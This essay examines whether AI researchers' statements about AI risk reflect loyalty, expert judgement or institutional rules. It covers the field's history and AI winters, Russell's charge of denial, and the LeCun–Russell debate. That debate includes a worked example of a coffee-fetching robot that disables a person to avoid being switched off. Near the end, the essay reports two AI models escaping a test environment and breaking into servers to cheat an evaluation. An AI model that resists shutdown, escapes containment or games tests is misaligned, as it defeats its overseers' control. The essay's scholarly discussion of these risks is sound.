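# How AI and Robotics Researchers' Motives and Community Norms Shape What They Say About the Risks of Their Work

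## The communities, their history and the terms of the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with machines that do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, reasoning, learning and solving problems. Robotics builds machines that sense and move in the physical world. Researchers in these fields disagree about how dangerous their work is. Some think it could lead to human extinction, some find that fear far-fetched, and some think the fear distracts from harm that AI already does. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have asked what leads researchers to say what they do about risk. Possible influences include their reasons for entering the field, the source of their money, the opinions their colleagues reward, and the evidence.

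### The communities

Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a misleading overgeneralisation to treat AI researchers as united in belief and purpose.

Academic AI dates from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, for which the mathematician John McCarthy coined the name. Laboratories were later led by McCarthy at Stanford, Marvin Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. The field grew quickly at those three universities and at the Stanford Research Institute, where work on a robot named Shakey drove research on planning, language and machine vision. Academic robotics therefore grew up partly inside AI, and by 1988 a task force on the computer science curriculum listed "AI and robotics" together as one of nine core areas. Commercial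 robotics has more to do with factories and vehicles, and companies tend to attach dates to their promises. Several car makers, for example, named 2020 as the year of the self-driving car.

Company laboratories have been involved in AI research from the start. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories brought McCarthy and Minsky to work with him in 1953, and the three signed the Dartmouth proposal with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. IBM's support then weakened, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. Companies returned to the field in the 1980s, and again in the 2010s with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now build many of the most capable systems.

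Alongside the builders, two communities study what AI systems may do to people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates both in their present form to the mid-2010s. AI safety works mainly on preventing accidents and loss of control. Its first concern was alignment, which means getting a system to behave as people intend, and the field grew out of the writings of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics works mainly on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. It grew out of older studies of how algorithms affect society and gained momentum after deployed systems had done visible, documented damage. Ethics researchers have had two conferences of their own since 2018, while safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference to themselves and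 publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

The two communities mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) traced co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. However, their keyword method also classed 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with a complete separation.

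Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted about 3,500 papers by how each deals with the other side, and classed 95.4 per cent as "disengagement". (Kasirzadeh lists affiliations with both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, so the same person can work in both a university and a company.) They describe disengagement as deliberate refusal, but they had a language model score the papers on a scale that gives the lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on making an image classifier more robust may have no reason to mention it. Only 32 papers counted as "radical confrontation". They write that confrontation at its worst turns into personal attacks, in which critics accuse the founders of AI safety of malign intent or dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers".

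### Who has paid for the work

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop, and companies paid their own participants. After that, the money came largely from the American armed forces, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) details. The Air Force, through its think tank RAND, funded nearly all of the Logic Theorist, Newell and Simon's program for proving theorems in logic. From 1962, a new office of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) turned a few small projects into a large field. An MIT computing project spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

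The military funded AI research, as it did research in other fields. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and that the sums for AI look small beside those for air defence and missile guidance. Historians still argue about how this funding affected the researchers. In the 1980s DARPA funded AI on the promise of direct military uses, while alarm about Japanese competition brought in other public money and private investors backed start-ups. Since the 2010s technology companies have become the main funders.

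### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest collapse after ambitious promises fail. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported on the perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects these and many later examples in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes a cycle in which an apparent breakthrough brings confident predictions and a rush of funding, then progress stalls and the funding disappears. She identifies one winter in the 1970s, after damning official reviews in Britain and the United States, and another that began in the late 1980s.

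Haigh denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973, when Britain's Lighthill report appeared, to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories may have suffered while the field as a whole grew.

Nobody disputes that the later AI winter happened. In 1984, at the height of a boom in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference of a coming collapse. In his worst case, the autonomous vehicles do not roll, every start-up fails, and everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh's sequel in Communications of the ACM, describes how much of this came true. DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies discovered that they needed experts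 to maintain the software meant to replace experts, and by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. Researchers on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

The AI winters matter to the debate about risk because a warning about very powerful AI includes a prediction that such AI is coming. A researcher who has watched such predictions fail, and watched colleagues lose their grants afterwards, has some reason to distrust the warning as well as the sales pitch. Not every researcher became cautious, though. Mitchell also lists bold forecasts from the recent boom and just before it, including one from 2008 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s. The earlier failures also don't establish that the next prediction will be premature.

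### The concepts

When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. The advice reflects a *community norm*, a written or unwritten rule of conduct that members of a field enforce on one another through praise, ridicule, hiring or review. Applicants could expect hiring committees to dislike the phrase, so nobody had to forbid it.

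*Framing* means choosing which aspects of a matter to present, for example by describing it as a bug, an accident, a misuse or a threat to humanity. If a program that ranks job applicants marks women down, a safety researcher will tend to say that its makers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher will tend to say that it reproduces an old injustice on a larger scale. Roytburg and Miller describe the general difference as one between control and justice. Both descriptions of the program can be accurate, but they suggest different remedies and different people to blame.

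*Downplaying* is describing a danger as smaller, later or less certain than the speaker's own evidence warrants. It is easy to confuse with sincerely believing that the danger is small. Suppose two roboticists tell a reporter that nobody needs to worry about machines escaping human control. One has seen test results that alarm her and has told her friends so. The other has looked into the matter and thinks the chance is negligible. Only the first is downplaying. A public statement alone therefore cannot establish downplaying without some sign of what the speaker knew or believed, such as an anonymous survey answer, a private letter or a change of tone after leaving a job.

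Much of what falls between lying and sincere scepticism is *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. McDermott described something close to it in 1976, in a passage that Mitchell quotes. A programmer names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" and then treats the name as evidence that the program understands. McDermott thought such a programmer may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". A researcher can convince himself in the same way that a danger isn't real, and he will then pass any test of sincerity because he believes what he says.

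A *selection effect* is a pattern that arises because certain people enter or stay in a group, not because the group changed them. If people who fear AI avoid careers in it, the field will show little fear even if no one in it has changed their mind. Haigh's account of the 1970s gives a real example, in which the laboratories that felt DARPA's cuts most were also the ones whose members gave keynotes and wrote memoirs, so people came to see the decade as bad for the whole field. Surveys face a related problem, *non-response bias*, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not.

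*Technical sweetness* is the attraction of a problem because it can be solved elegantly, whatever the use of the solution. The phrase goes back to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. On 13 April 1954 he told a security board of the US Atomic Energy Commission that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about its use only after they have succeeded (quoted with its source in WIST, 2025, a collection of quotations). He also said that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1949 was "a tortured thing", so one could argue against wanting the weapon at all, but that the 1951 design was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (as worded in Quotewise). Oppenheimer was recalling events under hostile questioning, and about bombs, so his remark is weak evidence of how scientists in general behave.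 It does describe a motive that involves no denial of danger, since someone drawn to a sweet problem may know perfectly well what the solution is for.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

A researcher who profits from saying that AI is safe may still be right, though all these concepts tempt people to infer otherwise. In the history of the field, both pessimists and optimists with something to gain have turned out to be right. According to Haigh, the British research council commissioned the Lighthill report to justify taking money away from one laboratory in Edinburgh. Yet one of the report's main complaints, that the methods of the time could not handle the number of possibilities in any realistic problem, was substantially right, and the mathematics of computational complexity confirmed it. Haigh also notes that people in computer graphics, databases and scientific computing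 made overoptimistic forecasts in the same years, and that engineers eventually met and surpassed them. Simon's forecasts about general human thought did badly over the same decades. Enthusiasts with something to gain made both sets of predictions, so their interest cannot explain why one set did better than the other.

Motive matters when a listener has only someone's word to go on. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a researcher tells her it is safe. If he would say so 95 times in 100 when the system is safe and 20 times in 100 when it is dangerous, the odds of safety become 95 to 20, or about 83 per cent. If his salary depends on the system, and he would say so 90 times in 100 even when it is dangerous, the odds become 95 to 90, or about 51 per cent. His word is then almost no evidence of safety, but it is still not evidence of danger. If he also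 gives her test results that others can repeat, she can examine those and stop worrying about his salary. The same arithmetic applies to a safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being large.

### Four explanations and where they part

One explanation is that researchers play down danger out of loyalty to their field and concern for their own careers. Another is that their low concern is an expert judgement, based on knowing how the systems work and where they fail. Critics of the warnings argue that talk of catastrophe promotes the people and companies building AI, because it makes their products sound powerful and draws attention away from present harm. The last explanation is that employers and publication rules decide what researchers may or must say, whatever their individual motives. One such rule requires papers to include a broader impact statement, which describes the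 work's likely good and bad effects on society.

These explanations are partly compatible, since different ones could be true of different people, but they have different implications. If researchers have little concern because of their expert judgement, concern should fall as knowledge of the systems rises. If the reason is loyalty and self-interest, concern should fall as people's stake in the work rises, regardless of how much they know. Surveys can try to separate these two explanations, but the people who know most about a system often make their living from it. If researchers talk about danger to promote their work, those who warn should go on building much as before. Some do, and they defend it with the replaceability argument, the claim that refusing to do a piece of work changes little because someone else will do it. If employers and rules govern what people say, people should talk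 differently after changing jobs, even if their views have not changed.

Two more questions are whether fiction draws people into the field and influences what they later fear, and whether military money attracts researchers, changes their work, or drives some of them to become refuseniks, who decline military funding or military work on principle. The question about military money is most pressing for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision on each attack.

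## The view that researchers play down danger out of loyalty and self-interest

Some of the researchers who worry most about AI think their colleagues' calm needs a psychological explanation. The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's leading textbook. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book *Human Compatible*, he wrote that a great deal of effort had gone into "various forms of denial". Russell thinks that superintelligent AI, which would outdo people at practically every mental task, could be catastrophic if it pursued a badly specified goal. He rebuts several of his colleagues' reasons for not worrying, and finds some so weak that he suspects they are motivated by "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field whenever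 somebody seems to attack AI.

### The AI100 report

Russell's main example comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a panel of experts every five years. The first panel had seventeen members, most of them AI researchers. In the overview of its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel dismissed the "race of superhuman robots" familiar from films as nowhere in sight and probably not even possible. To Russell's knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before said in public that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compares the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they have always known there will never be a cure. Many of the field's founders had wanted human-level machines, and Herbert Simon had expected them by 1980. The panel, made up of leaders in the field,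 seemed to give up that goal in half a sentence, and Russell complains that it offered no arguments or evidence.

Russell is right about the overview. The panel gives reasons there to think that superhuman robots are not on the horizon: existing systems do one task each, every application takes years of specialised research, and nobody has a general-purpose AI. These are reasons to expect slow progress, but they have no bearing on what is possible. However, Russell also reads the sentence as a claim about human-level AI in general, when the panel wrote about a race of robots like those in films. The panel had been asked to consider life in a typical North American city up to 2030. In the executive summary, two pages earlier, they made a more modest claim, that AI was no "imminent threat to humankind" and that machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The stronger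 sentence may be careless wording that the seventeen panel members were too busy to catch.

A different passage in the executive summary supports his case better. The AI100 panel wrote that if society approaches AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps will slow AI's development or drive it underground, and hold up work on making it safe. The panel, made up largely of AI researchers, was addressing the public, industry, governments, and researchers and their funders. It was therefore telling the people who fund and regulate AI research that alarm was itself a hazard. People defending their field could be expected to say this, though it may also be true. The panel did discuss lost jobs and invasions of privacy, and it asked for more money for research on fairness, security and social effects, but it had much less patience with the one danger that calls the field's central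 aim into question.

Others have more openly treated warnings as attacks. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, who sat on the panel and ran the Allen Institute for AI, comparing the fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into mechanical looms. He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who said during an argument with Elon Musk that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Musk had warned about a risk, and Zuckerberg answered as though Musk wanted to abolish the technology. Russell responds by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". Zuckerberg's remark shows little about researchers' norms, since he is not a researcher and had a company to defend, so Etzioni's is better evidence.

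### Why a field would disown its own ambition

Russell finds it odd that anybody would defend AI by saying that it will never succeed. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, offers a possible explanation in *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a comment for *New Scientist*. After ten years in the field, he believed the main reasons for researchers' unconcern were "cultural and historical". By 2012, several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks such as driving. In his view, when outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

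On this account, AI researchers wanted to protect the field's reputation by neither frightening the public nor looking like the people whose promises had ended in the AI winters. A researcher who warned that superhuman AI was a serious danger risked doing both, because the warning was alarming and included a bold prediction. Saying that superhuman machines are probably impossible avoids both problems, which may be why people who had spent their careers on AI could say it without feeling disloyal.

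Krueger adds that AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments for extinction risk. Ignorance is a different explanation from loyalty, because someone who has never read an argument needs no motive for failing to answer it. But loyalty might still explain why so few people read the arguments, if reading them brought no credit and some embarrassment. Krueger also points out that no safe experiment could settle whether a given system would kill everyone, which makes the concern easy to dismiss in a field that settles most of its questions by experiment.

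### Identity and career

Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, a leading figure in deep learning, has described in detail what it is like to doubt the work from inside. He published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) partly to correct a BBC headline that had him feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he never said. He had told the BBC that the subject is emotionally hard for insiders who have built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society. He argues that people want to think well of themselves, and that thinking well of their work gives them the energy to continue. Because the idea that the work could be greatly destructive is painful, he says, they brush it aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told Time magazine that year that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life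 and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

Bengio's own history fits this account. He read *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood the argument, but by his own description he had not taken in what it meant for him and his career. He thought it good that some people studied AI safety, and he continued his own work on giving neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He felt good about this work while "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, and he found some.

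Career stakes should also lead researchers to play down danger. A researcher's grants, students and reputation depend on a line of work, and she would lose all of them by concluding that it should stop. There is little direct evidence of this, however. Neither Krueger nor Bengio names a colleague who lost a post or a grant for warning about AI. The indirect evidence is better. The field had seen its funding collapse, people in it advised graduates to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of job applications, and its senior members warned the public that fear would slow the work.

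The phrase "self-interest" also tends to hide the difference between money and self-image, which lead to different expectations about who will keep quiet. If researchers keep quiet to protect their jobs, junior people without secure posts should be the quietest, and famous professors should feel free to talk. If they keep quiet to protect their sense of having done good, those who have spent the most years on the work should find the danger hardest to admit. Bengio had been doing research since 1986 and could hardly have lost his job over a blog post. The only loss he describes is to his sense of having done good.

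### Ridicule, silence and apparent agreement

A community can enforce a norm by ridiculing people who break it. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Krueger opens his comment with a White House press secretary who could not suppress her laughter when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to fear that AI would kill everyone. Bengio asks his colleagues to stop ridiculing each other's views as science fiction, and reminds them that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. Comparing fears about AI to films, as the AI100 panel also did, sways listeners before they hear any argument, because scientists don't want to be seen taking a film seriously.

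The reception of Russell's book shows how much respectability matters. A review of *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex contrasts it with *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a risk by giving a warning that sounded crazy. The reviewer, who is sympathetic to both books, calls Russell's "bizarrely normal" and values it partly as proof that top scientists now think the subject worth a book. He finds that it still includes the outlandish scenarios, but Russell dwells on them less and has better credentials. If a warning becomes easier to repeat once a famous computer scientist has made it, then people had reasons for not repeating it other than the strength of the argument.

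Social psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases in which people privately doubt an opinion but go along with it because they believe that everyone else holds it. Suppose that nine of the twenty people in a laboratory privately think that AI might escape human control, but each would say so only after two colleagues had. Nobody speaks. A new student who hears no worry from anyone for a year concludes that all twenty have considered the danger and found no cause for concern. If she arrived with a worry of her own, she now has a reason to drop it or keep it to herself. If two of the nine later get secure posts and speak up, the other seven follow, and a laboratory that had seemed unanimous turns out to be split nine to eleven, although nobody has changed their mind.

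The only first-hand evidence for this last step is a remark by Krueger. Before 2012 he already knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but he assumed that researchers "must have good reasons" not to worry, which is the same inference the student makes. His story does not quite fit the model, though, because he says that his colleagues had stopped asking the question, not that they were secretly worried. If so, they did agree with one another, and he was wrong to think that they had examined the matter.

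The public warnings of 2023 could be the sudden release of withheld concern that the model predicts, or they could be a response to new evidence. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May, as Sara Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared in the preceding months, so researchers had new evidence to consider just as more of their colleagues were speaking out. Some signatories may have been saying what they had long thought. Others had changed their minds, as Bengio, who signed the March letter, says he had.

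Researchers can also stay silent because they are busy, so anyone who takes silence as a sign of fear will misjudge many of them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not answer a survey on the future of AI. When *Scientific American* asked her about it for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email asking her to do more work.

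### Dreyfus at MIT

Hubert Dreyfus, a young philosopher at MIT, was shunned for criticizing AI in the 1960s, though he warned that it would fail, not that it was dangerous. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the field's celebrated early results were no step towards real intelligence, and compared them to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards flight to the moon. According to Marinetto (2021), in a review of Kate Darling's *The New Breed*, MIT's powerful AI researchers took this badly. Dreyfus's application for tenure stalled, and colleagues who worked with the AI group refused to have lunch with him.

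Marinetto was writing in passing, more than half a century later, so the details deserve some caution, especially any suggestion that the AI group held up the tenure case. Dreyfus had also called his neighbours alchemists, which would have strained relations anyway. But people who only think a colleague is wrong usually write a rebuttal. Refusing to eat with him goes further, and it warns everyone else in the building that they could be shunned for similar opinions.

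In 1965 a man got into trouble at MIT for doubting that machines were on their way to human intelligence. In the 2016 report, a panel of eminent researchers tried to reassure the public by doubting that superhuman robots were possible at all. A fixed opinion about what machines can do would not explain both events, but a norm of loyalty would, because doubting that AI would succeed threatened the field's promise in 1965 and calmed its critics in 2016.

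This flexibility makes the claim hard to test. If loyalty can explain both why researchers insist that AI will succeed and why they insist that it won't, it can explain almost anything they say. A test would have to compare how a field treats people who are equally wrong in opposite directions. Simon's forecast for 1980 was far too optimistic, and he and Allen Newell received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975. The award may not show indulgence towards an optimist, because Simon had also built working programs and Dreyfus had not, so his colleagues had other reasons to honour him. A better test would compare a critic and an enthusiast with similar records.

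### How well the diagnosis holds up

Etzioni attributes the warnings to fearful minds that fill in what they don't know. Russell calls this a "classic ad hominem argument", one that attacks the person instead of the claim. His own diagnosis of tribalism is an argument of the same type. He does answer his opponents' reasons before turning to their motives, and he introduces the diagnosis with "I suspect". But in using the word "denial", he assumes that the danger is real and that the other side is avoiding it. Sceptics could as easily describe the worried as people who enjoy feeling important. Neither description helps an outsider decide who is right.

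Russell also infers a motive from the poor quality of the arguments, but this inference is weaker than it looks. Able people say foolish things at conferences about subjects they haven't studied, so many of the remarks that annoyed him may show only the ignorance that Krueger describes. The panel gave no reasons for its statement, though two of its members, Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had given reasons elsewhere. Russell argues in the same article that those reasons are bad, but that doesn't show that Brooks holds his opinion out of loyalty.

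The disagreement may also have been smaller than talk of denial implies. According to Slate Star Codex, Russell's chapter on the debate ends with a quotation in which sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without any panic or ban on research, and differ only in which part they emphasise. If that was accurate in 2019, the two camps differed mostly in framing. It was no longer accurate in 2023, when many of those worried about AI asked for a pause.

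First-person accounts of ignoring the danger are subject to a selection effect, because they come from people who later took it seriously. A researcher who examined the arguments in 2015, found them unconvincing and went back to work has no reason to publish an essay about it. Converts may also misremember, since an honest earlier doubt can look like avoidance to someone who now thinks the danger obvious. The people giving these accounts are also committed to one side of the debate. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* quotes Krueger as saying that, on the current trajectory, the end of humanity is more likely than not. Bengio recognizes the difficulty and says that people on both sides, himself included, should examine the feelings behind their certainty.

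The timing of Bengio's change of mind casts some doubt on his own theory. He had reasons for his earlier calm. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were incompetent, and nobody could design safety mechanisms for machines of an unknown kind. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 did things he had not expected, and within a few months he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. This is roughly how a person should respond to evidence. His attachment to his work may have delayed him, and he is the best judge of that, but it did not delay him long once the evidence changed. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer with an even longer career, signed the statement on extinction that spring. If the pain of doubting one's life's work were the main obstacle, these two should have been among the last to speak.

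None of the three accounts contains a clear case of downplaying, as opposed to sincere unconcern. The clearest example in this literature comes from physics and does not involve loyalty. Bengio quotes Leo Szilard's recollection of disagreeing with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Fermi was following the good scientific habit of claiming no more than one can show.

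*Big bang, low bar* (2023) explains why this habit tends to prevail. Every scientist knows the slogan "correlation is not causation", and anyone who forgets it can expect colleagues to correct them. There is no slogan for the rule that greater potential damage should lower the bar for taking a risk seriously, so nobody is reprimanded for ignoring it. A field with norms like these would under-report catastrophic risks even if its members had no stake in the outcome, and to outsiders it would look much like a field protecting itself.

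Some people's opinions run against their apparent interests. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has spent years criticising the way companies build and release AI, so loyalty to them is an unlikely motive for him to play down danger. Yet he told AFP that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk", at least for now, because the scenarios were not concrete enough, as Jammot (2023) reported in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Conversely, Goudarzi lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who signed the statement on extinction, though few people had a larger stake in AI. Critics have other explanations for why executives talk about catastrophe, but Altman and Hassabis still don't fit a simple rule that people with a stake in AI will call it safe.

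The AI100 series also offers a rough test of this view over time. Its third panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reported in November 2026. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists among the panel's main findings that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The field had vastly more money at stake by then than in 2016, so if self-interest determined what researchers said about risk, the later panel should have been more reassuring. But it also had more evidence of danger. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on the report, describes how two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment that July and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find a way to cheat in an evaluation. A defender of Russell's view can reply that the panel had different members, and that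 the worry had become respectable by 2026, so they risked nothing by voicing it. Two reports ten years apart cannot settle which of these factors mattered more.

Better tests would compare what the same people say under different conditions. If fear of ridicule keeps worried researchers quiet, they should express more worry in anonymous surveys than in signed statements, and the gap should be widest where colleagues mock the subject most. If there is no gap, this explanation is wrong. If researchers read the safety arguments carefully, have nothing to lose by accepting them, and mostly remain unworried, then loyalty is not needed to explain why their colleagues are unworried.

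## The view that researchers' low concern is expert judgement

Researchers who aren't worried about AI usually say that they build the systems and know how little the systems can do, and that the public gets its fears from films. Andrew Ng made this case in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. Speaking for "those of us shipping AI technology", he said he saw no realistic path from current software to software that turns evil.

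Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had gone into more detail a few months earlier in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). A Roomba can find its way around rearranged furniture and circle any spot where it detects dirt, but it doesn't know that houses or people exist. Deep learning could train a program to pick out cats in videos without teaching it what a cat is. Brooks argued that a machine would have to understand human goals and motives before it could be evil towards anyone, and he thought that was probably centuries away. He told everybody to relax, and noted that films had been showing murderous computers since *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968.

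Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador also begin their 2019 Scientific American opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, with *2001*. A 2016 GeekWire report on Oren Etzioni's views likewise traced public opinion of AI to science fiction.

Films can't be the whole explanation. A machine with a badly specified goal can be dangerous without hating anyone. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell point out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the mathematician Norbert Wiener clearly described this danger in 1960, eight years before the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

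Much of the disagreement also comes from people picturing different things when they hear "AI". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a researcher who spends the day testing programs that find edges in images, and who therefore takes Nick Bostrom for a naive technophobe worried about an evil robot uprising. MIRI, which is itself worried about AI risk, praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the state of the art but thought he had barely addressed Bostrom's or Russell's arguments. Brooks was right about the Roomba, but whether he and the others also had good answers about much more capable machines depends on their particular arguments.

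### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng gave a reason for comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, though the comparison sounds like mockery. He told Splinter that in a few hundred years colonists on Mars may be dying of pollution, and somebody will ask how you can not care about them, but that it isn't productive to work on the problem today. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it. He also complained that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of people losing their jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

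Russell replies that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while laboratories are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

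This answers the point about distance but not the point about productive work. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. In 2015 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would be built, so research on controlling one could easily have been wasted. Yoshua Bengio later gave a similar reason for his own earlier lack of concern. Russell did propose a research programme, in which machines remain uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid drastic actions. It is less clear how much of that work applies to the language models that companies later built.

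Ng's argument also depends on when the danger would arrive. If it was several centuries off, he was right to worry about jobs instead. But if there was a one in ten chance that it was twenty years off, and safeguards would take twenty years to develop, then waiting meant a one in ten chance of being too late. Ng mentioned hundreds or thousands of years but added "I don't know", so he had little reason to rule out twenty.

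### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, when clever primates gained status and left more offspring. Intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and natural selection gave animals the goal of surviving. AI systems never went through natural selection, so on this view they will have only the goals that people give them. They mention orangutans, which are clever and live largely alone, and Asian elephants, whose females cooperate in close groups while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the desire for dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

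Russell answers that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself, because it can't achieve its goal once it is switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to survive and gain power. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves an online argument with LeCun, Zador and others in which he put the point mathematically. His example is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off before it reaches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

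Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of a switch-off is 5 per cent. The robot can expect 0.95 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is the better plan as long as the chance of a switch-off is above zero, even though nobody has programmed any fear or ambition into the robot.

Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. If pressing the button brings a 10 per cent chance that other people destroy the robot before it gets the coffee, its expected reward is only 0.90, and it does better to leave the person alone. LeCun preferred to change the objective by adding a penalty of 100 for harming anyone, so that the robot would never press the button for a cup of coffee. He thought designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out such safeguards, and compared this to building a car without brakes.

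Russell's calculation is correct for the robot he described, and LeCun and Zador are right that a different robot would behave differently. They disagreed about whether designers can anticipate everything that needs a penalty, when a very capable machine may find plans the designers never considered. LeCun thought designers wouldn't need to, because they could add new terms to the objective as problems appeared. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook's system was not especially clever but reached billions of people for hours every day, and its makers had still given it the wrong objective.

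Bengio, acting as a mediator, suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human existence was at stake. The figure is only illustrative, but one source of their disagreement is how much risk they would accept. LeCun compared AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings before engineers learned to build them better. The comparison is a good one if people survive each mistake and can still correct the machine, but Russell's coffee robot prevents people from correcting it.

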